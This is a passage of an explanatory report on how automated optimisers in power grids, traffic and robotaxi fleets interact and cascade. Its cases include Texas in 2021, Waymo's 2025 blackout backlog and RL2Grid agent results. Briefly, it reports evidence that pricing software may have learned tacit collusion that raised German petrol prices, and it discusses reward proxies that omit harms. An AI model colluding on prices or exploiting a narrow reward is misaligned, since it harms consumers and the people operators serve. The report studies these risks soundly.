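Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, analyse a market in which households pay the wholesale price as it changes. The grid operator forecasts demand for the next interval. In the simplest version, it assumes that demand will equal the last interval's. It then sets the price at the cost of producing the last megawatt-hour needed. Consumers see that price and adjust their use, and their new demand becomes the next forecast. The operator knows the generators' costs but does not know how consumers will react, because they don't submit bids. If *d* is total demand at a given price and *m* is the cost of one more megawatt-hour at a given level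 of demand, the price λ follows

λ(t+1) = m(d(λ(t)))

Whether this settles down depends on the price elasticities of demand and supply, which are the percentage changes in use and production when the price changes by 1 percent. The researchers prove that the market is stable if demand's elasticity is smaller than supply's at every price. If the ratio of demand's elasticity to supply's exceeds one, the market may become unstable.

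Suppose that in a simplified electricity market, generators produce 100 MW more for each dollar the price rises, while consumers use 80 MW less. If the price starts $10 above normal, consumers cut their use by 800 MW, the operator plans for that lower demand, and the price drops to $8 below normal. Consumers then use 640 MW more than normal, which pushes the price to $6.40 above. Each step multiplies the deviation by −r, where r is 80/100, or 0.8. If more homes install responsive devices and consumers cut 120 MW per dollar, r becomes 1.2 and the price swings grow instead of shrinking.

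| Step | Deviation from normal price, r = 0.8 | Deviation from normal price, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 | −$8 | −$12 |
| 2 | $6.40 | $14.40 |
| 3 | −$5.12 | −$17.28 |
| 10 | $1.07 | $61.92 |

If the price updates every five minutes, ten steps take 50 minutes. No device in the second market is faulty, and each one cuts its owner's bill by reacting strongly to price. The device that raises r above 1 may be identical to all those before it, so a regulator who tested devices one at a time would approve every one.

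One remedy is to move the price only halfway towards its newly calculated value. With r at 1.2, the deviation then goes from $10 to −$1 to 10 cents, and the market stays stable until r reaches 3. But the price also takes longer to reflect a real shortage. Roozbehani and colleagues describe this kind of choice as a trade-off between volatility, reliability and efficiency. Another remedy is for consumers, or companies acting for them, to submit bids, so that the operator can account for their response before setting the price.

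The model leaves out congested lines, limits on generators and shortages of reserves. It also assumes that enough households pay a live price. Most still pay fixed tariffs, and some flexible tariffs announce prices a day ahead, which breaks the feedback loop between price and demand within the day. A car can also shift only as much charging as its battery needs, so real swings could not grow for ever. The result is best read as a warning about how a market could behave if much more of its demand became automatic.

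### Australian wind and solar farms at negative prices

Generators also react to prices, and in Australia they reacted faster than the market's own timetable. When electricity supply exceeds demand, the wholesale price can turn negative, so that producers pay to generate. At −$1,000 per megawatt-hour, a wind farm producing 120 MW loses $120,000 an hour, so the obvious response is to stop generating.

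AEMC's *Semi-scheduled generator dispatch obligations* (2021), a ruling by the commission that makes Australia's electricity market rules, describes a wind farm that cut its output in response to a forecast price. At 17:00 its output was rising towards the grid operator's target for 17:05. A price of −$1,000 was then forecast for the next five minutes. Output fell sharply from 17:02 and reached zero well before 17:05, although most of the turbines remained available and the wind had dropped only slightly. The owner submitted a new bid at 17:02 to withdraw from the market, but it took effect only for the interval ending at 17:10. The farm did the same at 17:42, when its target was more than 120 MW.

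The operator's solver assumed that the farm would meet its target, so no replacement power was ready. As the farm's output fell, the grid's frequency left its normal band of 49.85 to 50.15 Hz. The timing suggests that the shutdown contributed, but 120 MW is small for a market with 56,000 MW of generating capacity, so other things were probably going wrong at the same time.

The Australian Energy Regulator, which had asked for the new rule, warned that the effect would have been larger if several farms had acted at once. The detailed example concerns only one farm, though accounts of the episode sometimes describe farms switching off together. The regulator called the problem emerging and not yet major.

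To show a trend, it counted how often wind and solar farms in South Australia fell more than 20 MW below target while prices were negative, and found a large increase over two years. An analyst writing for RenewEconomy rebuilt the data and found that at least 40 percent of these shortfalls had a cause other than price. Newer farms were also larger, so an ordinary forecasting error could easily exceed 20 MW. The analyst agreed that some farms were shutting down in response to price, but did not think the data clearly showed this was becoming more common.

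AEMC reports that some generators used automated dispatch software, in some cases possibly without linking it to their market bids. It does not say that the software learned from data or that it controlled this wind farm. Some owners had little left to optimise because their contracts required them to cut output at negative prices, as RenewEconomy's *Regulator seeks quick fix to stop wind and solar farms ducking out* explains.

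Until 2021 the rules only capped these farms' output, and only in certain intervals, so a farm could drop to zero at any time. The new rule, in force from 12 April 2021, requires each farm to follow its target in every interval and allows only deviations caused by the available wind or sun. If the operator has capped a farm's output, the farm must stay below the cap even when the wind picks up.

Farms can still avoid negative prices by changing their bids, which can take effect from the next five-minute interval. The solver can then account for the withdrawal in advance and schedule other generation. This modest intervention supplies the missing information that causes the instability in the price model. The regulator also considered relying on the charges that generators already pay for disturbing the frequency. It chose a constraint instead because it found that these charges gave generators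 little reason to follow a target and that strengthening them would need a major overhaul.

Many plants on a common schedule still change their output at once, as Spanish renewables did before the Iberian blackout, but the operator at least knows when to expect the change.

### How better routes can make journeys longer

On roads, the shared signal is travel time. The economist Arthur Pigou described the basic problem in 1920. In the modern version, two roads connect the same towns. The wide one always takes an hour. The narrow one takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes an hour only if everyone uses it.

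Each driver sees that the narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the average journey lasts an hour. If drivers split evenly, half of them take an hour and the other half take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. In general the average is

(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x²

which is smallest at x = ½. No driver has made a mistake. Each ignores the delay that one more car adds for everyone behind it, much as a routing objective ignores the people who live on the street.

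An app's operator might also hesitate to recommend the even split, because half the users would get the hour-long route while the others saved 30 minutes, and anyone sent on the longer route could save time by ignoring the recommendation. A toll on the narrow road worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would produce the same split without any instructions. But counting the toll, every driver would still give up the equivalent of an hour, so drivers gain only if the toll money is returned to them.

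Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (2002) that if delay on every road rises in a straight line with traffic, no network, however complicated, does worse than Pigou's example. Drivers who choose their own routes then spend at most a third more time in total than under the best possible plan. The loss can be greater when congestion sets in abruptly. If the narrow road takes x⁴ hours, selfish drivers still average an hour, but the best plan averages 28 minutes.

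Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road can make everyone's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two routes. The northern route is a narrow road followed by a motorway, and the southern route is a motorway followed by a narrow road. Each motorway takes 45 minutes, and each narrow road takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. Drivers split evenly between the routes, so each narrow road takes 20 minutes and every trip takes 65.

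The authorities now build a very short link from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. A driver who uses both narrow roads can avoid the motorways, and at first this takes only about 40 minutes, so everyone switches. Each narrow road then carries 4,000 cars and takes 40 minutes, which makes every trip 80 minutes, 15 more than before the link opened. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because a route with one motorway now takes 85 minutes, but closing the link would return every trip to 65 minutes.

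People do fall into this trap, at least in a laboratory. Rapoport, Kugler, Dugar and Gisches (2009) paid volunteers to choose routes through computerised networks of this type. With practice, the players moved towards the worse outcome, even though it sharply reduced their earnings. The evidence from real streets is weaker. New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990 and expected gridlock, but traffic reportedly flowed better than usual. However, the closure lasted only one day and officials had warned drivers about it, so it doesn't show that the street normally slows the city's traffic.

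Estimates of the travel time lost to uncoordinated driving in real cities are mostly well below the theoretical worst case. Youn, Gastner and Jeong (2008) simulated assumed levels of traffic on the road networks of Boston, London and New York, and calculated that uncoordinated drivers could waste up to 30 percent of their travel time. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) used records of journeys by thousands of students in Singapore, and estimated that total travel time was 11 to 22 percent above the best achievable. Neither study shows how much of the loss anyone could recover. Google's ten-city rerouting experiment raised speeds on the segments it targeted by only about 2 percent.

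### Models of AI players and learning agents

The optimisers described so far follow fixed rules or simple habits. Software that learns or plans ahead might avoid these problems by predicting how other optimisers will respond, or it might run into new problems.

Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025) examined this for an electrical grid in a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. In a noncooperative game, each player acts in its own interest, without a binding agreement. The researchers varied how widely the players used AI and studied the effect on social welfare, which in electricity markets usually means the value of the power to consumers minus the cost of producing it. They found that the spread of AI could undermine efficiency, but only if the players' possible actions were unconstrained, enough players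 used AI, and clearly inefficient decisions were possible.

The first condition is the most useful, because operators and regulators can change it. The price example roughly shows what a constraint can do, although its model is much simpler than RAND's. Suppose the devices in the unstable market can shift no more than 500 MW in total. A deviation of $3 grows to −$3.60 and then $4.32, but after that it swings steadily between −$5 and $5, so the limit caps the swings without ending them. Australia's rule is a stronger constraint, because it removes the surprise as well as limiting the action.

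*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how AI agents might jointly cause problems in a future smart grid. Trading agents could copy one another and make prices volatile. They could also learn to keep prices high without agreeing to do so (tacit collusion). The mixture of different agents could also make the market chaotic. The researchers built these scenarios from earlier work. The scenarios are useful for deciding what to monitor, but they provide little evidence of how likely these outcomes are.

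Some evidence of tacit collusion comes from a real energy market, though a retail one. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. The higher prices drivers paid are an observed harm. But the researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in pricing patterns and could not see what the programs were doing, so the study does not prove that the software had learned to collude.

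For roads, the evidence on learning agents comes from simulation. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated human drivers sharing roads with self-driving cars that learned routes by trial and error (*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*). Even in very simple networks, the cars often failed to settle on the best routes or took a long time to do so, and human drivers could face longer journeys in the meantime. Each car was learning in traffic that included other cars still learning, so a route that worked one day could fail the next.

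A larger test by some of the same researchers, *URB* (2025), used 29 real road networks with realistic traffic. Even after long and costly training, the leading learning methods rarely did better than the simulated humans. This is reassuring in one respect, since a company has little reason to deploy a method that rarely beats ordinary drivers. Better methods may change that, and simulation can't fully test them. Psarou and colleagues point out that nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes, so the cars would have to learn partly on real streets, where their mistakes would delay people who had not agreed to take part.

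## How failures pass between energy, transport and logistics

An operator can protect its own system in a way that damages another, and then suffer from that damage itself. Suppose a power grid runs short of electricity and its operator cuts off some customers, which is known as load shedding. If this also cuts power to the compressors that push gas through pipelines to power stations, the stations lose fuel, generation falls again, and the operator has to cut off more customers. A sequence like this, in which each failure makes the next more likely, is called a *cascade*.

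### How a loop multiplies the first cut

Suppose each megawatt of load shedding also removes g megawatts of generation. An initial cut of S megawatts costs the grid gS of generation, which the operator has to match with a further cut of gS. That costs another g²S, and so on. The total cut is

S + gS + g²S + … = S / (1 − g)

At g = 0.2 this is 1.25S, and at g = 0.5 it is 2S. It grows without limit as g approaches 1. In the table, the first round is the initial cut of 1,000 MW.

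| g | Total cut | Rounds needed to come within 1 percent of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,250 MW | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 MW | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 MW | 44 |

Gas already in the pipelines keeps power stations running for a while, so each round may take hours, and early totals can be a poor guide to the final size of the cascade. After three rounds, the cascade is almost over if g = 0.2, but if g = 0.9 the total has reached 2,710 MW, only about a quarter of its final size.

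The value of g depends partly on which customers the operator cuts off. Protecting enough gas facilities to lower g from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the total cut from 2,000 MW to 1,250 MW. Protection helps most when g is high, since lowering g by 0.01 saves about 15 MW at g = 0.2 and about 240 MW at g = 0.8. But software that tried to disconnect as few households as possible would cut off the compressors early, because a large one can use as much power as thousands of homes and the software's objective would not include the lost fuel.

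In the formula, g is fixed and the damage is reversible, but neither is quite true in a freeze. A gas plant that loses power may also lose the heating on its pipes, and if they freeze, the gas supply stays down even after power returns.

### Texas, February 2021

A loop of this kind occurred in Texas in February 2021, though the cold caused most of the damage. The main account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets North American reliability rules. Between 8 and 20 February, 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states broke down, lost output or failed to start. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable to ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. That was nearly half of its record winter demand.

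Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. Nine minutes at that level would have allowed many more generators to disconnect automatically, and the whole grid would probably have collapsed. ERCOT's operators ordered load shedding, which peaked at 20,000 MW. Smaller cuts in neighbouring regions brought the total to 23,418 MW, the largest controlled load shedding in US history.

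This was the right decision for the grid, but it was terrible for the people cut off. More than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the outages. The causes included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and existing illnesses that the cold made worse.

The cuts also reached the gas industry. Utilities keep lists of circuits they try not to disconnect, such as those serving hospitals, but a gas facility gets on the list only if somebody identifies it as critical. Nobody had done so for most of the gas production and processing facilities the inquiry surveyed. Some had even joined schemes that paid them to give up power in an emergency. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin counted 67 electricity meters in the gas supply chain enrolled in one such ERCOT scheme. A steady payment can be worth a few hours without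 power to a gas company, but the scheme paid for the reduction in demand without subtracting the generation that might be lost when gas facilities were cut off.

Freezing was still the biggest cause of the generating-unit failures. FERC and NERC attribute 44.2 percent of them to frozen equipment and 31.4 percent to fuel problems, including 27.3 percent to gas shortages. Cold and bad weather also caused 43.3 percent of the fall in gas production, while power losses at gas facilities caused 21.5 percent. Those power losses include load shedding and weather damage such as fallen lines, and the share due to load shedding is unknown. Gas output had started to fall about a week before the load shedding began.

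These figures allow a rough estimate of g. If power losses caused 21.5 percent of the gas problem, and the gas problem caused 27.3 percent of the failures, then power losses caused about 6 percent of the failures. Six percent of 34,000 MW is about 2,000 MW, a tenth of the load that ERCOT shed, so g is about 0.1. At that value, the loop makes the total cut 11 percent larger than the initial one. The estimate is crude because it treats the share of failures as the share of megawatts lost and counts power losses from fallen lines as load shedding. But the percentages also include the week before load shedding, which makes its effect look smaller. If g was 0.3, the total cut was 43 percent larger than the initial one.

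The loop was foreseeable, because after a freeze in 2011 federal investigators had attributed 29 percent of gas production outages in one Texas basin and 27 percent in another to blackouts or other cuts in electricity supply. After the 2021 crisis, the inquiry recommended identifying critical gas facilities and keeping them out of demand-reduction schemes, and Texas passed a law to designate them. Throughout the crisis, people ordered the power cuts, and utilities carried them out with conventional equipment and prepared lists. The inquiry does not attribute the failure to AI or to an optimiser.

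Protecting gas facilities from power cuts also means longer outages for other customers. Suppose a utility has to cut 40 percent of its load. If it protects 20 percent, it can rotate the cuts among the other 80 percent, so those customers are without power half the time. If it protects 50 percent, the remaining customers are without power 80 percent of the time. In a freeze, the longer outages could kill people who would otherwise only have been uncomfortable, so designating every gas well as critical would be a mistake.

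Some of the harm spread along supply chains without affecting the grid again. Austin's city utility told its largest customers to shut down, including chip factories belonging to Samsung, NXP and Infineon. Samsung later told investors that the stoppage had affected about 71,000 wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, at a time when carmakers were already short of chips. Cutting power to a chip factory does not reduce the fuel supply, so its g is zero. That made it a good choice for the grid, and the grid operator had no reason to account for the lost car production.

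### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

In San Francisco, a power failure disrupted traffic partly by creating a backlog of requests from driverless taxis to remote staff. A fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local utility, contributed to an outage across nearly a third of the city and darkened many traffic lights. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that a car waits for the answer once it has sent a request.

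Asking is sensible for one car at one dark junction. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its fleet had since grown, and a big outage prompts many cars to ask at once.

The following invented figures show how quickly an outage can overload the team that answers cars' requests for help. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. That keeps about seven people busy, so a team of ten has capacity to spare. In an outage, each car also asks for help at two dark signals for every hour it drives. The work would now need 20 people, twice the team's size, and the earlier queue formula no longer gives a finite wait. The backlog stops growing only because waiting cars don't make new requests. By then each car drives for 20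 minutes between requests and waits about 20 minutes for each answer, so about half the fleet is standing still at any time.

The sequence of events that day comes from Waymo's filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency submitted with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals. |
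| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and replies slow down. |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes. |
| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, and the city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area. |
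| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold to Waymo about a car blocking a fire unit. |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service. |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

Cars remained on the streets after the service stopped because they still had to get to a parking place or depot. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. After more than 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

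These numbers reflect more than the confirmation queue, since Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic and erratic drivers. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. The surge in confirmation requests cannot easily explain the incident with the car at the substation either, because that happened more than two hours before the surge. This incident is the only documented case in which the trouble on the roads reached the source of the power failure, but the city does not say that it delayed the repairs.

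The city's evidence is patchy because its staff were dealing with an emergency and had little time to record what each car did. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. First responders recorded moving stranded cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two. The city says it cannot cleanly separate the harm the cars caused from the harm the outage would have caused without them.

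Stranded cars also took up the time of emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40 percent more calls than usual. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold. Waymo's queue for its cars and its queue for the people trying to move them were both overloaded in the same emergency. There had been a warning during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

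Most of this failure lay outside the AI software that drives the cars. By Waymo's account, the cars could recognise dark signals in most situations. The backlog formed because a company rule made cars wait for an answer, and the company had too little capacity to answer hundreds of them at once. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Untangling them may require moving one car before another, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

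### What changed before July and November 2026

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alert for sudden rises in cars' requests for help with dark traffic signals. It had also added a way to mark a district as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. Both are good fixes for another power cut, but they were not designed for the next emergency, which was a traffic jam.

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to watch the fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. Crowds and unexpected road closures trapped Waymo cars, even though the city had planned ahead and set up a geofence, an electronic boundary for keeping vehicles out. Some cars stood for so long that their batteries ran out and they had to be towed, but the jam delayed the tow trucks. Some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.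 Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, puts the number of cars affected at around a dozen, while local television reported dozens. Clark mentions no injuries, though one car caught fire after driving over fireworks.

Stricter state rules on emergencies had come into force only three days earlier. Under the rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an emergency zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. In December, a Waymo car was still blocking a street 21 minutes after the city's first message. The two-minute limit is much better, but a car hemmed in by traffic cannot meet it.

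San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary that "reports indicated that public safety manual overrides did not work as designed" on 4 July. He also asked for live data on the robotaxis and tests showing that they can cope with large crowds. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes the letter and a reply from Waymo, which says it has successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and is working with officials on the lessons learned.

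A state law followed on 30 September. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have enough communications capacity for the most remote-assistance sessions they may need at once, send local technicians to incidents, and tell cities where their cars are during a fleetwide failure. Cities can seek civil penalties, and Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* says these apply when a car blocks responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency. The ambulance delay in December seems to meet that condition.

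The capacity rule addresses the right problem because it is based on the peak rather than the average. But a company may have enough phone lines and too few people to answer them, and if it estimates its peak from ordinary days, it will get the number badly wrong. The law also takes effect only on 1 July 2028, by which time there could be many more driverless cars.

Waymo's response to the floods of November 2026 suggests that it had learned something from earlier failures. In May, it had recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove into flooded roads in Texas, and had tightened the limits on driving in bad weather. When a severe storm hit San Francisco on 18 November, the company had already reduced its fleet, and it paused the service shortly after 11 a.m. At least five cars still got stuck, according to the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis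 de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stood at a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff moved it to the right-hand lane.

Five days later, Waymo stopped the service at 4 a.m., before the next storm arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). In December it had waited until almost an hour after the backlog began. Pausing early is probably the safest choice for the road network, but it requires a forecast, and there is none for a substation fire. It also shifts some of the harm to passengers. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital. A precautionary shutdown will do more harm as more people come to rely on the cars.

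California also barred Waymo from freeways that month, but for a separate reason. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state acted because the cars had repeatedly entered active roadworks.

### A model in which two networks fail together

The physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues proposed the best-known general model to explain why systems that depend on each other can collapse suddenly, in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010). Their example was the Italian blackout of 2003, in which power stations and the communications network relied on each other.

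The model has two networks, and every node in one depends on a partner in the other. Some nodes in the first network fail at random, and their partners fail with them. These failures may split each network into pieces. Only nodes in the largest piece keep working, so the rest fail, along with their partners. This repeats until no more nodes fail.

Suppose both networks are large and have random links, with an average of k links per node. If a share p of the nodes survives the initial failure, the share P that still works at the end satisfies

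P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

For a single network, the formula is the same without the square. The square appears with two networks because a node has to belong to the largest piece of both. The next table gives the solutions for k = 4.

| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

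Near the threshold for collapse, one more percentage point of initial damage destroys everything left in the coupled networks. A single network of this kind declines gradually and falls apart completely only after losing 75 percent of its nodes. An engineer who tested each network separately would therefore see no sign of the sudden collapse.

A single network with a few very well-connected hubs usually survives random failures well, because most failures hit minor nodes. In the paired model, hubs make collapse more likely, because a hub may depend on a minor node in the other network. Some of the same researchers later found that if a small enough share of nodes depend on a partner, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline again. This supports giving some facilities their own backup power, even if protecting all of them is impossible.

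### Why electricity does not behave like the model

The model's main weakness is that it equates being connected with working. On a real grid, power shifted from a failed line can overload a distant line that is still connected. In April 2025, excessive voltage was shutting down Spain's power stations while its grid was still mostly intact. The model can also overestimate failures, because it treats any small piece that breaks off as no longer working, but a real town with its own power station may still have electricity.

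In *Do Topological Models Provide Good Information about Electricity Infrastructure Vulnerability?* (2010), Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and in a standard test network. For each failure, they compared measures based only on the pattern of connections with the size of the blackout in a model that included power flows. The overall trends were partly similar, but for individual failures the measures were only mildly correlated with blackout size. Hines and his colleagues concluded that judging vulnerability from connections alone can be misleading.

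They criticised this whole family of methods, not Buldyrev's paired model in particular, but the criticism applies to that model at least as strongly because it uses the same shortcut in two networks. The model is a useful proof that dependence *can* cause sudden collapse, but it would be unwise to use its thresholds to decide how much damage a real city can withstand.

The model also leaves out queues. In San Francisco, most of Waymo's cars could still connect to its remote staff, who were still working but were short of time. A model of connections would have shown little wrong. In Texas, the dependence between gas and electricity was partial and delayed, because many gas facilities kept their power, and pipelines held some gas in reserve. The simple loop with g below 1 probably fits that case better than a model in which every node fails at the same moment as its partner.

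### When coupling reduces the damage

Mert Korkali and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017). A power grid's communications network lets operators see which lines are overloaded and reduce the flow on them before they trip. The paired model includes the danger of linking the two networks but leaves out this benefit.

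The researchers compared the simpler paired model with three versions of a power grid that used its communications network to control a cascade. The versions differed in how easily failures could pass between the grid and the network. In all but the most extreme version, more coupling made the grid less vulnerable, the opposite of what the paired model predicted. This result also comes from simulation, and it depends on the control system making good decisions with the data it receives.

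A control link can reduce a grid's average loss in a disturbance but increase its worst-case loss. Suppose a grid without a link loses 1,000 MW of supply in a disturbance. With a working link, operators limit the loss to 400 MW, but if the link fails during the disturbance, confusion raises the loss to 1,500 MW. The link reduces the average loss as long as it fails in less than about 55 percent of disturbances. If it fails in 10 percent of them, the average loss is 510 MW, about half the loss without the link, but the worst-case loss is still 50 percent higher.

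It therefore helps to decide which connections to add and which to weaken. Waymo's blackout alert adds a connection by sending the cars information about the grid, which makes them less dependent on remote staff. In Texas, information needed to flow the other way, from gas companies to the utilities that decide which circuits to cut. The Texas list can be ready before winter, but the blackout alert has to reach the cars while the power is out, so its data link needs backup power.

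## How learned controllers and AI agents behave in tests

Conventional software, market rules and human decisions caused most of the harm described so far. A learned controller can cause the same kinds of harm, but it can also fail because of its training.

Unfamiliar conditions are one source of trouble for learned controllers. A neural network relies only on patterns in its training data, so it may behave oddly in a storm that matches none of them. A conventional solver still applies the power line limits it was given, even in such a storm.

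Training also needs a numerical reward, which is only a proxy for what the operators want. Railway operators want passengers to get home, but minutes of delay are easier to count in a simulator. Training does not account for anything the reward omits, just as a solver does not account for anything its objective omits.

Learned decisions are also hard to inspect, because a network's numerical weights do not show which limits it will stay within. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) warns that operators of the largest supercomputers would be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser. TenneT's grid tool, GridOptions, partly avoids this difficulty. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, it shows evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation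 to accept or reject.

### Learning to run a simulated grid

*Reinforcement learning* trains a controller, usually called an agent, by trial and error. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is the best public test of this method on power grids. It consists of 39 simulated tasks designed with grid operators. The agent has to keep a grid running for a month, or about 8,000 five-minute steps.

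At each step the agent receives the *state*, which lists the output of every generator, the demand at every point, how close each line is to its capacity, and which lines cannot yet be reconnected. The state leaves out voltage and reactive power, so an agent trained this way would not have had the data to detect the voltage problem that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

The agent then picks an *action*. In 32 of the tasks, it switches lines on or off or changes how they connect at a substation. In the other seven, it changes how much the generators produce. Switching costs almost nothing, but the number of options grows quickly. A substation with seven connected elements has 55 possible rearrangements, and one on the larger grids can have more than 65,000. The easiest tasks therefore give the agent a shortlist of 50 actions.

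The simulator works out the new flows and returns a *reward*:

R = α × survival + β × line margin + η × cost

The survival term is positive for every step the grid keeps running. The margin term adds up the spare capacity on all the lines, counting an overloaded line as negative. The cost term is negative and covers energy losses and changes to generation. Marchesini and colleagues tried several values for each weight and kept those that gave the best results, so the weights don't reflect how much harm an overload would do to a city. Because the margin term is a sum, spare capacity on a quiet line can offset an overload on a busy one.

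An *episode* ends after a month, or earlier if the grid fails to meet demand or part of it is cut off. The agent then starts again, and over many episodes the algorithm makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. The algorithm also discounts future rewards. With the setting the researchers chose, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A reward an hour away counts for 28 percent of an immediate one, and a reward four hours away for less than 1 percent, so the agent has almost no incentive to prepare in the morning for the evening peak.

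### What the agents scored

The simulated grids have 14, 36 or 118 substations. Some tasks include scheduled maintenance, and some also disconnect lines at random. A line that stays overloaded for more than two steps disconnects automatically.

Marchesini and colleagues tested three widely used learning algorithms on the switching tasks, first alone and then with simple rules based on what human operators do. Under one rule, the agent takes no action while every line is below 95 percent of its capacity. Under the other, software uses those periods to restore the original layout, one substation at a time. The table shows the best average share of the month survived on the easiest version of each task.

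| Grid | Best agent alone | Best agent with operators' rules |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 74% | 99% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random failures | 6% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 15% | 19% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random failures and batteries | 7% | 28% |

On the smallest grid, one algorithm kept the power running for 7 percent of the month, but for 86 percent when it was barred from acting while the grid was healthy. This suggests that needless switching caused many of its failures. Even with help, the best agent kept the 36-substation grid running for only about nine days. Agents that adjusted generation instead of switching lines never kept the grid running for more than a quarter of the month on average.

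These results come from basic methods trained for at most 48 hours on ordinary processors, and the researchers say some did worse than they had expected. The tests also did not include a human operator or a conventional solver running the grid over the same months, so they do not show how much worse the agents were than current practice. However, real grids are harder in some ways. They can have thousands of nodes, and their operators must be ready for the loss of any element, whereas RL2Grid only disconnects some lines at random.

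### When training includes safety constraints

RL2Grid also has versions with explicit safety constraints. One forbids unmet demand and isolated sections of grid, and the other limits how many line overloads and forced disconnections may build up over an episode. The researchers tried a common method that trains the agent to maximise

reward − λ × (expected violations − allowed violations)

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls once it complies, as if a city kept raising its noise charge until enough trucks left the street. The agent can still break the limit during training, and afterwards if the penalty never changed its behaviour enough.

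The constrained agent did badly even on the grid with 14 substations. It often exceeded the thresholds, and its overloads were more severe than those of agents trained without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. The size of the breaches is hard to judge because the main text gives zero as the threshold for unmet demand, while the appendix gives it as the threshold for line overloads. The result shows that adding a safety term to training can make a controller less safe, but it comes from one method on one small grid and can't show that constrained learning fails in general.

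### Blocking unsafe actions

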